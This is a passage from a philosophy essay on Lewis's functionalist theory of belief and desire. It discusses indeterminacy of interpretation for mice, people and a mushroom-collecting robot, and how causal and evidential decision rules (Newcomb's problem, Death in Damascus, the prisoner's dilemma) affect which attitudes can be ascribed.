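The obvious interpretation is that mice 1 to 3 are in Mₐ and mice 4 to 6 are in M_b. But if "few exceptions" allows one exception for each mental state, we can also swap mouse 3 and mouse 6. Mouse 3 is then in M_b but behaves untypically for that state, and mouse 6 is an untypical case of Mₐ. The other two mice in each state still behave as they should. There are nine possible swaps like this, and each mouse is in three of them, so it is indeterminate which state each mouse is in.

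The argument for people takes the following steps:

1. Start with a scheme that fits well and identifies a mental state M with a physical state Q. Lennie is in Q and George isn't.
2. Define a physical state Q′ that is just like Q, except that Lennie's particular way of being in Q doesn't count as being in Q′, and George's particular way of not being in Q does.
3. If there are very many people in Q and very many who aren't, this exchange makes no significant difference to what is typical. Elliott calculates that if we exchanged one resident of Los Angeles for a New Yorker two feet shorter, the average height in Los Angeles would change by about 150 nanometres.
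4. A scheme that identifies M with Q′ therefore fits as well as the original. On the original scheme Lennie is in M, and on the new one George is, so it is indeterminate whether either of them is.
5. The same reasoning applies to every mental state, to whole systems of beliefs and desires, and to almost any two people.

Elliott concludes that we could interpret anyone as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires. The earlier absurd assignments arise because we can assign different contents to the same physical states. Here we can assign ordinary contents, such as that emeralds are green, to different physical states, so a preference for natural contents doesn't rule these assignments out.

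The argument assumes a very large population, which for Lewis includes everyone who ever lives and people in similar possible worlds. Elliott thinks there are good reasons for this. If a scientist on a remote island cloned one eccentric man a dozen times, this shouldn't change what Lennie believes, even if hardly anyone else is in the same state. Most of the beliefs that people could have will also never be held by anyone, so we can identify those beliefs with physical states only by considering people who might have had them.

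One solution is to prefer schemes with fewer exceptions. This would exclude all the exchanges among the mice, but it would also exclude the cases for which Lewis introduced populations. Whenever Karl wants fame in an untypical way, we could reduce the number of exceptions by redefining the physical state so that Karl isn't in it. We would also have to say that the madman whose pain Lewis described in an earlier paper isn't in pain, because his state comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him concentrate on mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers.

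Elliott has more sympathy for preferring natural physical states. Having mostly a-type neurons is a more natural state than having mostly a-type neurons unless one is mouse 3, or being mouse 6. But people's brains may not have natural states that play the same role in everyone. After an injury, a region that normally processes one sense can start to process another. If we insisted on natural states, we might have to deny that someone who sees with an unusual part of her brain really sees. Elliott suggests avoiding this by weighing naturalness against the number of exceptions. We would still have to explain what makes one physical state more natural than another, which he thinks will be hard to do without subjective judgements. He also mentions the option of requiring that a state have the function of playing a role, not just that it play the role in most cases.

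Elliott doesn't think any of this is a reason to give up functionalism. The problem is also less serious for the thousand robots than for people, because their designer gave them all the same registers. Storing 0.1 in the register for K is a simple physical state that plays the same role in nearly every robot. We would need a state like "storing 0.1, unless one is robot 417, or being robot 562" to exchange two robots, and such a state doesn't belong in an explanation of how these machines work.

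### A robot that is the only one of its kind

There may be only one mushroom robot. Lewis says that if Karl were a unique being, it would have been right to consider him alone. He adds in a footnote that human hardware might vary so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of his counterparts. The robot's kind would similarly consist of the robot at different times and as it might have been. If its counter works for years and then breaks, the entry of 0.1 will still have the role it usually played in those years, so the robot can have an unjustified belief.

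The case is less clear if the counter has been broken from the start. If we include robots correctly assembled from the same drawings in other possible worlds, the actual robot is an exception among them. But as Elliott notes, Lewis extended the human population to other worlds only as far as this doesn't make the actual majority exceptional. Under the same restriction, the robot can't be an exception, because it is the whole actual population. Elliott would drop the restriction, because it seems possible that the only person who is ever in pain is a madman. We would then have to decide which possible robots to include, because if the mistake is in the drawings, robots built from them will have it too.

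The robot also belongs to larger kinds, such as machines that run the same program, or machines that store probabilities in a database. Lewis doesn't expect a definite answer about which kind counts in hard cases. If different kinds lead to different attitudes, the robot's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We can then ascribe to it only the attitudes that all the eligible schemes assign or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them assigns.

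We must also decide whose standards of reasonableness apply to the robot. Elliott remarks that when Lewis compares Karl's basic values with "ours", Lewis means human values, because Karl is human. Elliott has no doubt that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires.

One reason to still use human standards for the robot is that our concepts of belief and desire come from everyday psychology, which people use mainly to understand one another. If we drop the presumptions of everyday psychology, we need others to replace them, or the formal constraints will again allow absurd assignments of probabilities and utilities. The robot's designer was also human and presumably gave it a goal that people can understand, though the designer's intention is only evidence of what the robot wants.

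On the other hand, human values might lead us to misinterpret machines. Schwarz's robot could be looking for landmines instead of mushrooms, and it might then want to destroy whatever it finds. By swapping two of its utilities, we could also build a robot that wants mushrooms burnt for no further reason and so puts them in the furnace. If we judged this robot by human standards, we might conclude that it wants to keep the mushrooms safe and mistakes the furnace for a jar, even if it has often watched mushrooms burn there.

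This suggests that we should use different standards for beliefs and desires. Any agent that learns about things it hasn't observed needs inductive biases, and ours are the only ones we have reason to call sensible, so we can apply them to the robot. For basic desires we could use a weaker standard that excludes only very contrived ones, such as caring more or less about mushrooms depending on how many deliveries one has watched. If the robot has seen what the furnace does, we can say that it wants its mushrooms burnt. If it has never seen inside the furnace or the jar, it may be indeterminate whether it wants them burnt or has confused the furnace with the jar.

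The thinner standard might also allow the greedy assignment, since a basic desire to stand in front of rusty hatches is no more contrived than a basic desire to have mushrooms in a store. To exclude that assignment, we would have to look inside the robot, where the entry for K helps determine what the robot does.

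## Causal or evidential expected utility

At the hatch, the robot's choice neither affects the setting of the mechanism nor provides any evidence about it. Other acts are evidence about states that they don't affect, and then we have to decide which probabilities to use for those states. Let A be an act. We can define two quantities by adding up over all states s that the robot can't influence:

Evidential expected utility of A = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | A) · V(A and s)

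Causal expected utility of A = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · V(A and s)

The evidential formula weights each state by its probability given that the robot does A. The causal formula uses the same unconditional probabilities for every act. The two formulas agree at the hatch because P(K | L) equals P(K).

The evidential expected utility of an act is its V, the average value of the worlds where the robot does it. The textbook's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this in favour of the evidential rule, because it seems plausible that a rational agent chooses the act she finds most desirable. The evidential formula also works when the act influences the states. The student deciding whether to study might have a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. With the chapter's utilities, studying scores 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and not studying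 scores 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6. To use the causal formula, we would need states that studying doesn't affect, such as the state in which she would pass only if she studied. Causal decision theorists accept this complication because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they think a theory of rational choice has to take an act's consequences into account.

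### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in which the rules disagree. In a version for the robot, a transparent box contains 1,000 mushrooms, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 mushrooms or none. The robot can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor filled the opaque box if it expected the robot to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the robot to take both. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, perhaps because it runs a copy of the robot's program. The robot knows all this, and its V is the number of mushrooms it ends up with.

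| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The evidential scores are:

One box: 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000

The causal scores use the robot's unconditional probability that the opaque box is full, written m. Taking one box scores 1,000,000 · m, and taking both scores 1,000,000 · m + 1,000. The causal rule therefore recommends taking both boxes whatever m is, while the evidential rule recommends taking one.

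Philosophers have argued about the problem for over fifty years without reaching a consensus. Defenders of one-boxing point out that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. A friend who could see inside would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw, so you already know her advice. Two-boxers add that the people who left with 1,000 never had the chance to get a million. The chapter compares them to dark-haired people in a game with two buttons, "blonde" and "dark". Pressing the button that matches your hair wins you a million if you are blonde, but only a thousand if you are dark-haired. Those who press "blonde" do better on average, but this is no reason for dark-haired players to press it.

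The rules also differ on whether the robot should look into the opaque box before choosing. After looking, it would take both boxes under either rule. If the predictor is as reliable as before, it has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so a robot that follows the evidential rule expects only 11,000 mushrooms if it looks. That robot would therefore give up some mushrooms to keep the box closed.

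### What the robot's choice shows

Suppose the robot takes only the opaque box. On the evidential rule, we can say that it wants mushrooms, trusts the predictor and knows that its choice has no effect on what is in that box. On the causal rule, a robot with these attitudes would take both boxes, so we have to ascribe different ones. It might dislike taking the transparent box enough to give up more than 1,000 mushrooms to avoid it, or it might believe that its choice affects what is in the opaque box.

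A slight suspicion would be enough. Let q be the robot's probability that taking one box makes the opaque box full and taking both makes it empty. If its choice has no such effect, the opaque box is full with probability m. The causal scores are then

One box: q · 1,000,000 + (1 − q) · m · 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − q) · m · 1,000,000

Taking one box is better if q is above 0.001. We can test the suspicion by putting more mushrooms in the transparent box. A robot that follows the evidential rule will go on taking one box until the transparent box contains 980,000, when taking both also scores 10,000 + 980,000 = 990,000. To predict this on the causal rule, we have to set q at 0.98, and so say that the robot is almost certain it can now influence what the predictor did yesterday.

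If the robot takes both boxes, we can ascribe ordinary attitudes to it under the causal rule but not under the evidential rule. Let r be the robot's probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the robot makes. Under the evidential rule, taking one box scores r · 1,000,000 and taking both scores (1 − r) · 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one box is better if r is above 0.5005. Under this rule, a robot that takes both boxes and cares only about mushrooms must therefore regard the predictor as hardly better than a coin toss, even if it has seen 99 correct predictions out of 100.

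The choice of rule can also affect which beliefs we attribute to people in more ordinary situations. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. In the chapter's example, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and someone who believes the companies gives cancer a probability of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Smoking has an evidential expected utility of 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · (−9) = −7, and not smoking has −2. On the causal rule, smoking is better by 1. If she stops smoking because she is afraid of cancer, she may still fully accept the companies' story on the evidential rule, but on the causal rule she must think that smoking might cause cancer.

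So we can't first work out what an agent believes about boxes or cigarettes and then ask which rule she follows. Schwarz acknowledges in a footnote to *Imaginary Foundations* that a full account of the functional role would have to specify whether choices maximise causal or evidential expected utility.

### Lewis's two rules

In 1974 Lewis required Karl's behaviour to maximise expected utility and referred readers to Jeffrey's book, where the rule is evidential. Stalnaker had already suggested a causal version to him in a 1972 letter, later published as Stalnaker (1980). In it, Stalnaker supposes that you took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and didn't get the million. If you had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that you would get the million, but you have no reason to wish you had taken one, because "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

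Lewis had adopted the causal rule by 1981, when *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988) was first published. He praises Jeffrey's theory as simple, elegant and powerful, but judges it "not quite right". He says that in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" to get good news about things we can't control. He grants that the evidential rule usually gives the right answers, but thinks a complete explanation of why they are right has to mention causal relations. The states in his own formula are hypotheses about how the things that matter to the agent depend causally on what she does.

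Two years later, Lewis defined fit in terms of conditional expectations, which is the evidential rule again. By his own standards, this definition gives the wrong result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Karl wants money, trusts the predictor, knows that the predictor has already acted, and takes both boxes. Lewis thinks these attitudes make Karl's choice rational, but the definition implies that they don't fit it.

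Lewis partly reconciles the two texts by admitting that his definition leaves out, among other things, the causal aspect of rationalised behaviour. He evidently regards the evidential formula as a harmless simplification, but he doesn't redo his argument with the causal formula.

### Indeterminacy under the causal rule

The argument does need some repair. On the evidential rule, an act's score depends only on the worlds where the agent performs it, so Lewis can rearrange the probabilities of those worlds and leave the rest alone. Schwarz points out that on the causal rule, the same probabilities for the states affect the score of every act. Suppose we move all the probability of the L worlds to L and D, but don't change the S worlds:

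| World | P | V |
|---|---|---|
| L and K | 0 | −20 |
| L and D | 0.5 | 6 |
| S and K | 0.3 | 2 |
| S and D | 0.2 | 2 |

L still scores 6 on the evidential rule, because a world with probability 0 doesn't affect the average. S scores 2, so the assignment fits a robot that carries the mushrooms through. But the unconditional probability of K is 0.3, so L scores 0.3 · (−20) + 0.7 · 6 = −1.8 on the causal rule, and the robot should stay put.

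Schwarz guesses that the argument can be adjusted, because it would be odd if an agent's beliefs were radically indeterminate on the evidential rule but fully determinate on the causal rule. For a single decision, the adjustment is easy. Let U(A) be the causal expected utility of A on the original assignment. Choose any probabilities P′ for the states, and set

V′(A and s) = U(A), for every act A and every state s

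The new causal expected utility of A is then

the sum, over all states s, of P′(s) · U(A) = U(A)

because the probabilities P′(s) sum to 1. Every act keeps its score, whatever P′ is. In the table above, we only need to change −20 to 6, and the assignment fits on the causal rule too. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the robot originally gives 0.3 to the opaque box's being full. One box then scores 300,000, and both boxes score 301,000. On a rival assignment, the robot is certain that the opaque box is full, but V′ is 300,000 wherever it takes one box and 301,000 wherever it takes both. It cares which boxes it takes, and not how many mushrooms are in them.

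We can extend this to a robot that makes one choice after receiving some evidence. For each possible course of evidence E, we let V′(A and s and E) be the causal score that A originally had after E. A longer series of choices is harder, because the score of an early act depends on what the robot expects to see and do later, so P′ can't differ from P about that. But Williams's rearrangement preserves an agent's choices on the causal rule, which suggests that the problem extends beyond single decisions. The assignments with state-dependent utilities are also rivals on the causal rule, since they preserve every product of a state's probability and an outcome's utility. So although the causal rule excludes some assignments that the evidential rule allows, including many from the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, we still need constraints on what an agent may reasonably believe and want.

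### Choices that reveal neither kind of expected utility

Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, distinguishes two notions of preference that go with the two rules. Your preference for X over Y is causal if you judge that things would go better with X true than with Y true. It is evidential if you judge that things are better if X is in fact true than if Y is. He sees no need to decide which of them is preference proper, but he argues that choices don't directly reveal either. In his example, a highly reliable predictor has predicted which of three acts an agent will choose, and the act has no influence on the prediction:

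| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Suppose the agent starts by giving each prediction a probability of 1/3. Under the causal rule, A scores about 5.3, and B and C both score 8. B scores more than A whenever the probability that the predictor expected C is above 1/11. But if the agent is inclined to choose B, she should become more confident that the predictor expected B. If she gives that prediction a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, A scores 10.15 and B only 9.7. If she is inclined to choose C instead, she should become more confident that the predictor expected C, which makes B better than C. According to Schwarz, A is the only stable choice, so a rational agent will end up choosing it.

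With these numbers, A and C are both worth 5 at the end if the agent is certain of "predicted A", so A isn't strictly best. If she has a little doubt and divides it equally between the other predictions, C is slightly better. We can fix the example by lowering the value of C in the first column from 5 to 4. A is then strictly best when the agent is confident of "predicted A", and the reasoning about B and C doesn't change.

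The agent chooses A although she causally preferred B when she started to deliberate. She also evidentially prefers B, because with a nearly perfect predictor B is worth about 10 and A about 5. Her choice shows only a third kind of preference, for the act she would settle on after deliberating. An interpreter who took her choice to show her original causal preference would conclude that she gave "predicted C" a probability of at most 1/11, when she gave it 1/3. So if the role uses the causal rule, it must also specify whether P is the agent's probability function before or after she deliberates.

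P and V may be hard to recover from the third kind of preference. According to Schwarz, a 1991 paper by Ellery Eells and William Harper shows, in effect, that these preferences violate some popular axioms of decision theory. This isn't surprising, because the way deliberation changes the agent's probabilities depends on which options she thinks she has. Schwarz doesn't know whether these preferences determine probabilities and utilities at all.

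In some cases deliberation doesn't lead to a stable choice. A man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted where the man will be, and such predictions are very reliable. If the man leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, he should expect Death to be there, which makes it better to stay. If he leans towards staying, it becomes better to flee. Suppose an assignment fits only if the agent's act is still best once he is confident that he will do it. Then whatever the man does, we can't say that he wants to live, trusts Death's predictions and knows that he can't influence them. That can't be right, because these attitudes are what make his situation unpleasant. A functionalist could say that the man should remain undecided, or that the role allows for acts that result from indecision.

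### Probabilities for one's own acts

In these examples, the agent uses what she knows about her inclinations to predict what she will do. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who is still deciding should have probabilities for her own acts. The evidential rule seems to need them, since it uses P(s | A), which is P(s and A) divided by P(A), and P(A) must be above 0. But these probabilities are hard to measure. If we offer the robot a prize for correctly predicting that it will take both boxes, it can win the prize by taking them. So its acceptance may not tell us what it expected to do before we made the offer.

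The size of P(A) makes no difference to the score the evidential rule gives A, because multiplying the probabilities of all worlds where the robot does A by the same factor doesn't change P(s | A). The robot's designer could therefore omit P(A) and store the conditional probabilities directly, such as 0.99 for a full box given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

The size of P(A) can matter on the causal rule. The robot's unconditional probability that the opaque box is full should be

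P(full) = P(one box) · 0.99 + P(both boxes) · 0.01

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever this number is. But in Schwarz's example, the agent's probabilities for her own acts determine which act has the highest causal score. We could build a causal robot that never predicts its own acts and keeps its probabilities for the predictor's guesses fixed while it deliberates. If it gave each guess a probability of 1/3, it would choose B or C, even though a reliable predictor would probably have foreseen either choice and made a different act better.

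Other philosophers allow probabilities for acts but object to how the evidential rule uses them. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, mentions the suggestion that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. If the robot does this, the opaque box has the same probability of being full whether it takes one box or both, so even the evidential rule recommends taking both. The two rules would then agree on what the robot's choice shows.

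In the smoking case, defenders of the evidential rule reach a similar result with the tickle defence. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, someone who notices this desire already has her evidence about the gene. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she needn't stop under the evidential rule. Similarly, a robot that could read its own program might learn from it everything the predictor knew.

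But whether the robot's act is evidence about the box depends on P, which is part of what we want to find out. Suppose the robot can't read its program, and it has watched the predictor correctly predict 99 of 100 robots of the same model. A reasonable inductive method would lead it to expect a correct prediction about the next robot. It needs some reason to make an exception for itself, and still being in the middle of deliberating doesn't seem to be one, since the other robots deliberated too.

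### What could settle the rule

If platitudes of common sense define belief and desire, as Lewis held in 1974, common sense should settle whether the expected utility rule is causal or evidential. But in 1981 Lewis admitted that many philosophers who understand the issues well disagree with him about Newcomb's problem, which would be surprising if the platitudes included either rule. Schwarz finds his students divided too, and few of those who favour taking one box accept the evidential rule. Many of them argue that committing yourself to one box makes it likely that you will find a million in it. After some discussion, they agree that this reasoning supports taking only one box even if both are transparent, although the evidential rule then recommends taking both.

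Perhaps common sense requires only that people do what they think will serve their desires. The two rules usually agree about which act that is. Where they disagree, we could accept some indeterminacy, as Lewis does in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) when the best schemes of interpretation conflict. We might then say that a robot that takes one box definitely wants mushrooms, but that it is indeterminate whether it believes its choice affects the box.

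Even if rationality requires us to follow the causal rule, having beliefs and desires can't require us to follow it without exception. Someone who thinks that the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible will say that rationality settles the rule. If the causal rule is both the correct standard of rational choice and part of what defines belief and desire, anyone who takes one box must have an unusual belief or desire. But Lewis thinks that people who take one box to manage the news are irrational, and this criticism makes sense only if they can have ordinary beliefs and desires and still choose badly. Philosophers who recommend taking one box seem to be an example, since they agree that their choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

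Anyone who uses the causal rule also has to choose among several versions of it. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses Cian Dorr's example of Frank, who has devoted his life to defending a deterministic system of laws that he is convinced is true. Frank is fairly sure that he won't give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's view of counterfactuals, if Frank had done something he didn't do, the past would have been the same but the laws would have been different. So if he were to donate, he would have devoted his life to a mistake. Allan Gibbard and William Harper weight each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. By their formula, combined with Lewis's view, Frank should not donate, even if he would like to. If he donates anyway, an interpreter who uses this formula has to conclude that he has doubts about the laws or doesn't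 much mind having devoted his life to a mistake.

A variant of Jordan Howard Sobel's theory avoids this result by counting only what the act would cause. But Frank might want to speak the truth for its own sake. Whether he speaks the truth isn't a causal consequence of what he says, so this variant implies that his desire is irrelevant to what he should say. We then couldn't use the desire to explain what he says.

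The best answer seems to be that the robot's design settles which rule it follows. An engineer could change the robot's stored probability that the box is full from 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing to 0.5 given either, and leave the unconditional probability alone. A robot that follows the evidential rule would then switch from taking one box to taking both, while a robot that follows the causal rule would take both before and after the change.

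The engineer has to know which entries are probabilities before she can do this. But the two rules agree in ordinary cases, so she can interpret the entries using the robot's behaviour at hatches and the constraints on reasonable beliefs and desires. She can then check which formula the processor applies to them. Lewis's comparison with pocket calculators suggests that she should consider all robots of the same model. If these robots follow the causal rule, but one of them takes a single box because of a loose wire, we needn't say that it believes it can influence the past. Its entries have the same content as those in the other robots.

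This answer makes the rule another unknown, along with P and V. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many absurd interpretations are possible if we don't restrict how an agent gets from its goals to its choices. We avoid most of them if we allow only the evidential rule and a few versions of the causal one. However, if a robot looks up its movements in an enormous table, there may be no fact about which rule it follows. The same may be true of people, since our brains might not compute either formula.

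The two rules may also conflict more often for robots than for people. Suppose two prisoners each have to decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets 5 years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 8 years. One prisoner is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. On the evidential rule, confessing scores 0.8 · (−5) + 0.2 · 0 = −4, and staying silent scores 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · (−8) = −2.4, so she should stay silent. On the causal rule she should confess, because this shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. A robot that works with others of the same model could be much more than 80 per cent confident that they will choose as it does, and it might face such choices every day. To interpret its entries, the engineer would have to begin with choices it makes on its own, such as the choice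 at the hatch.
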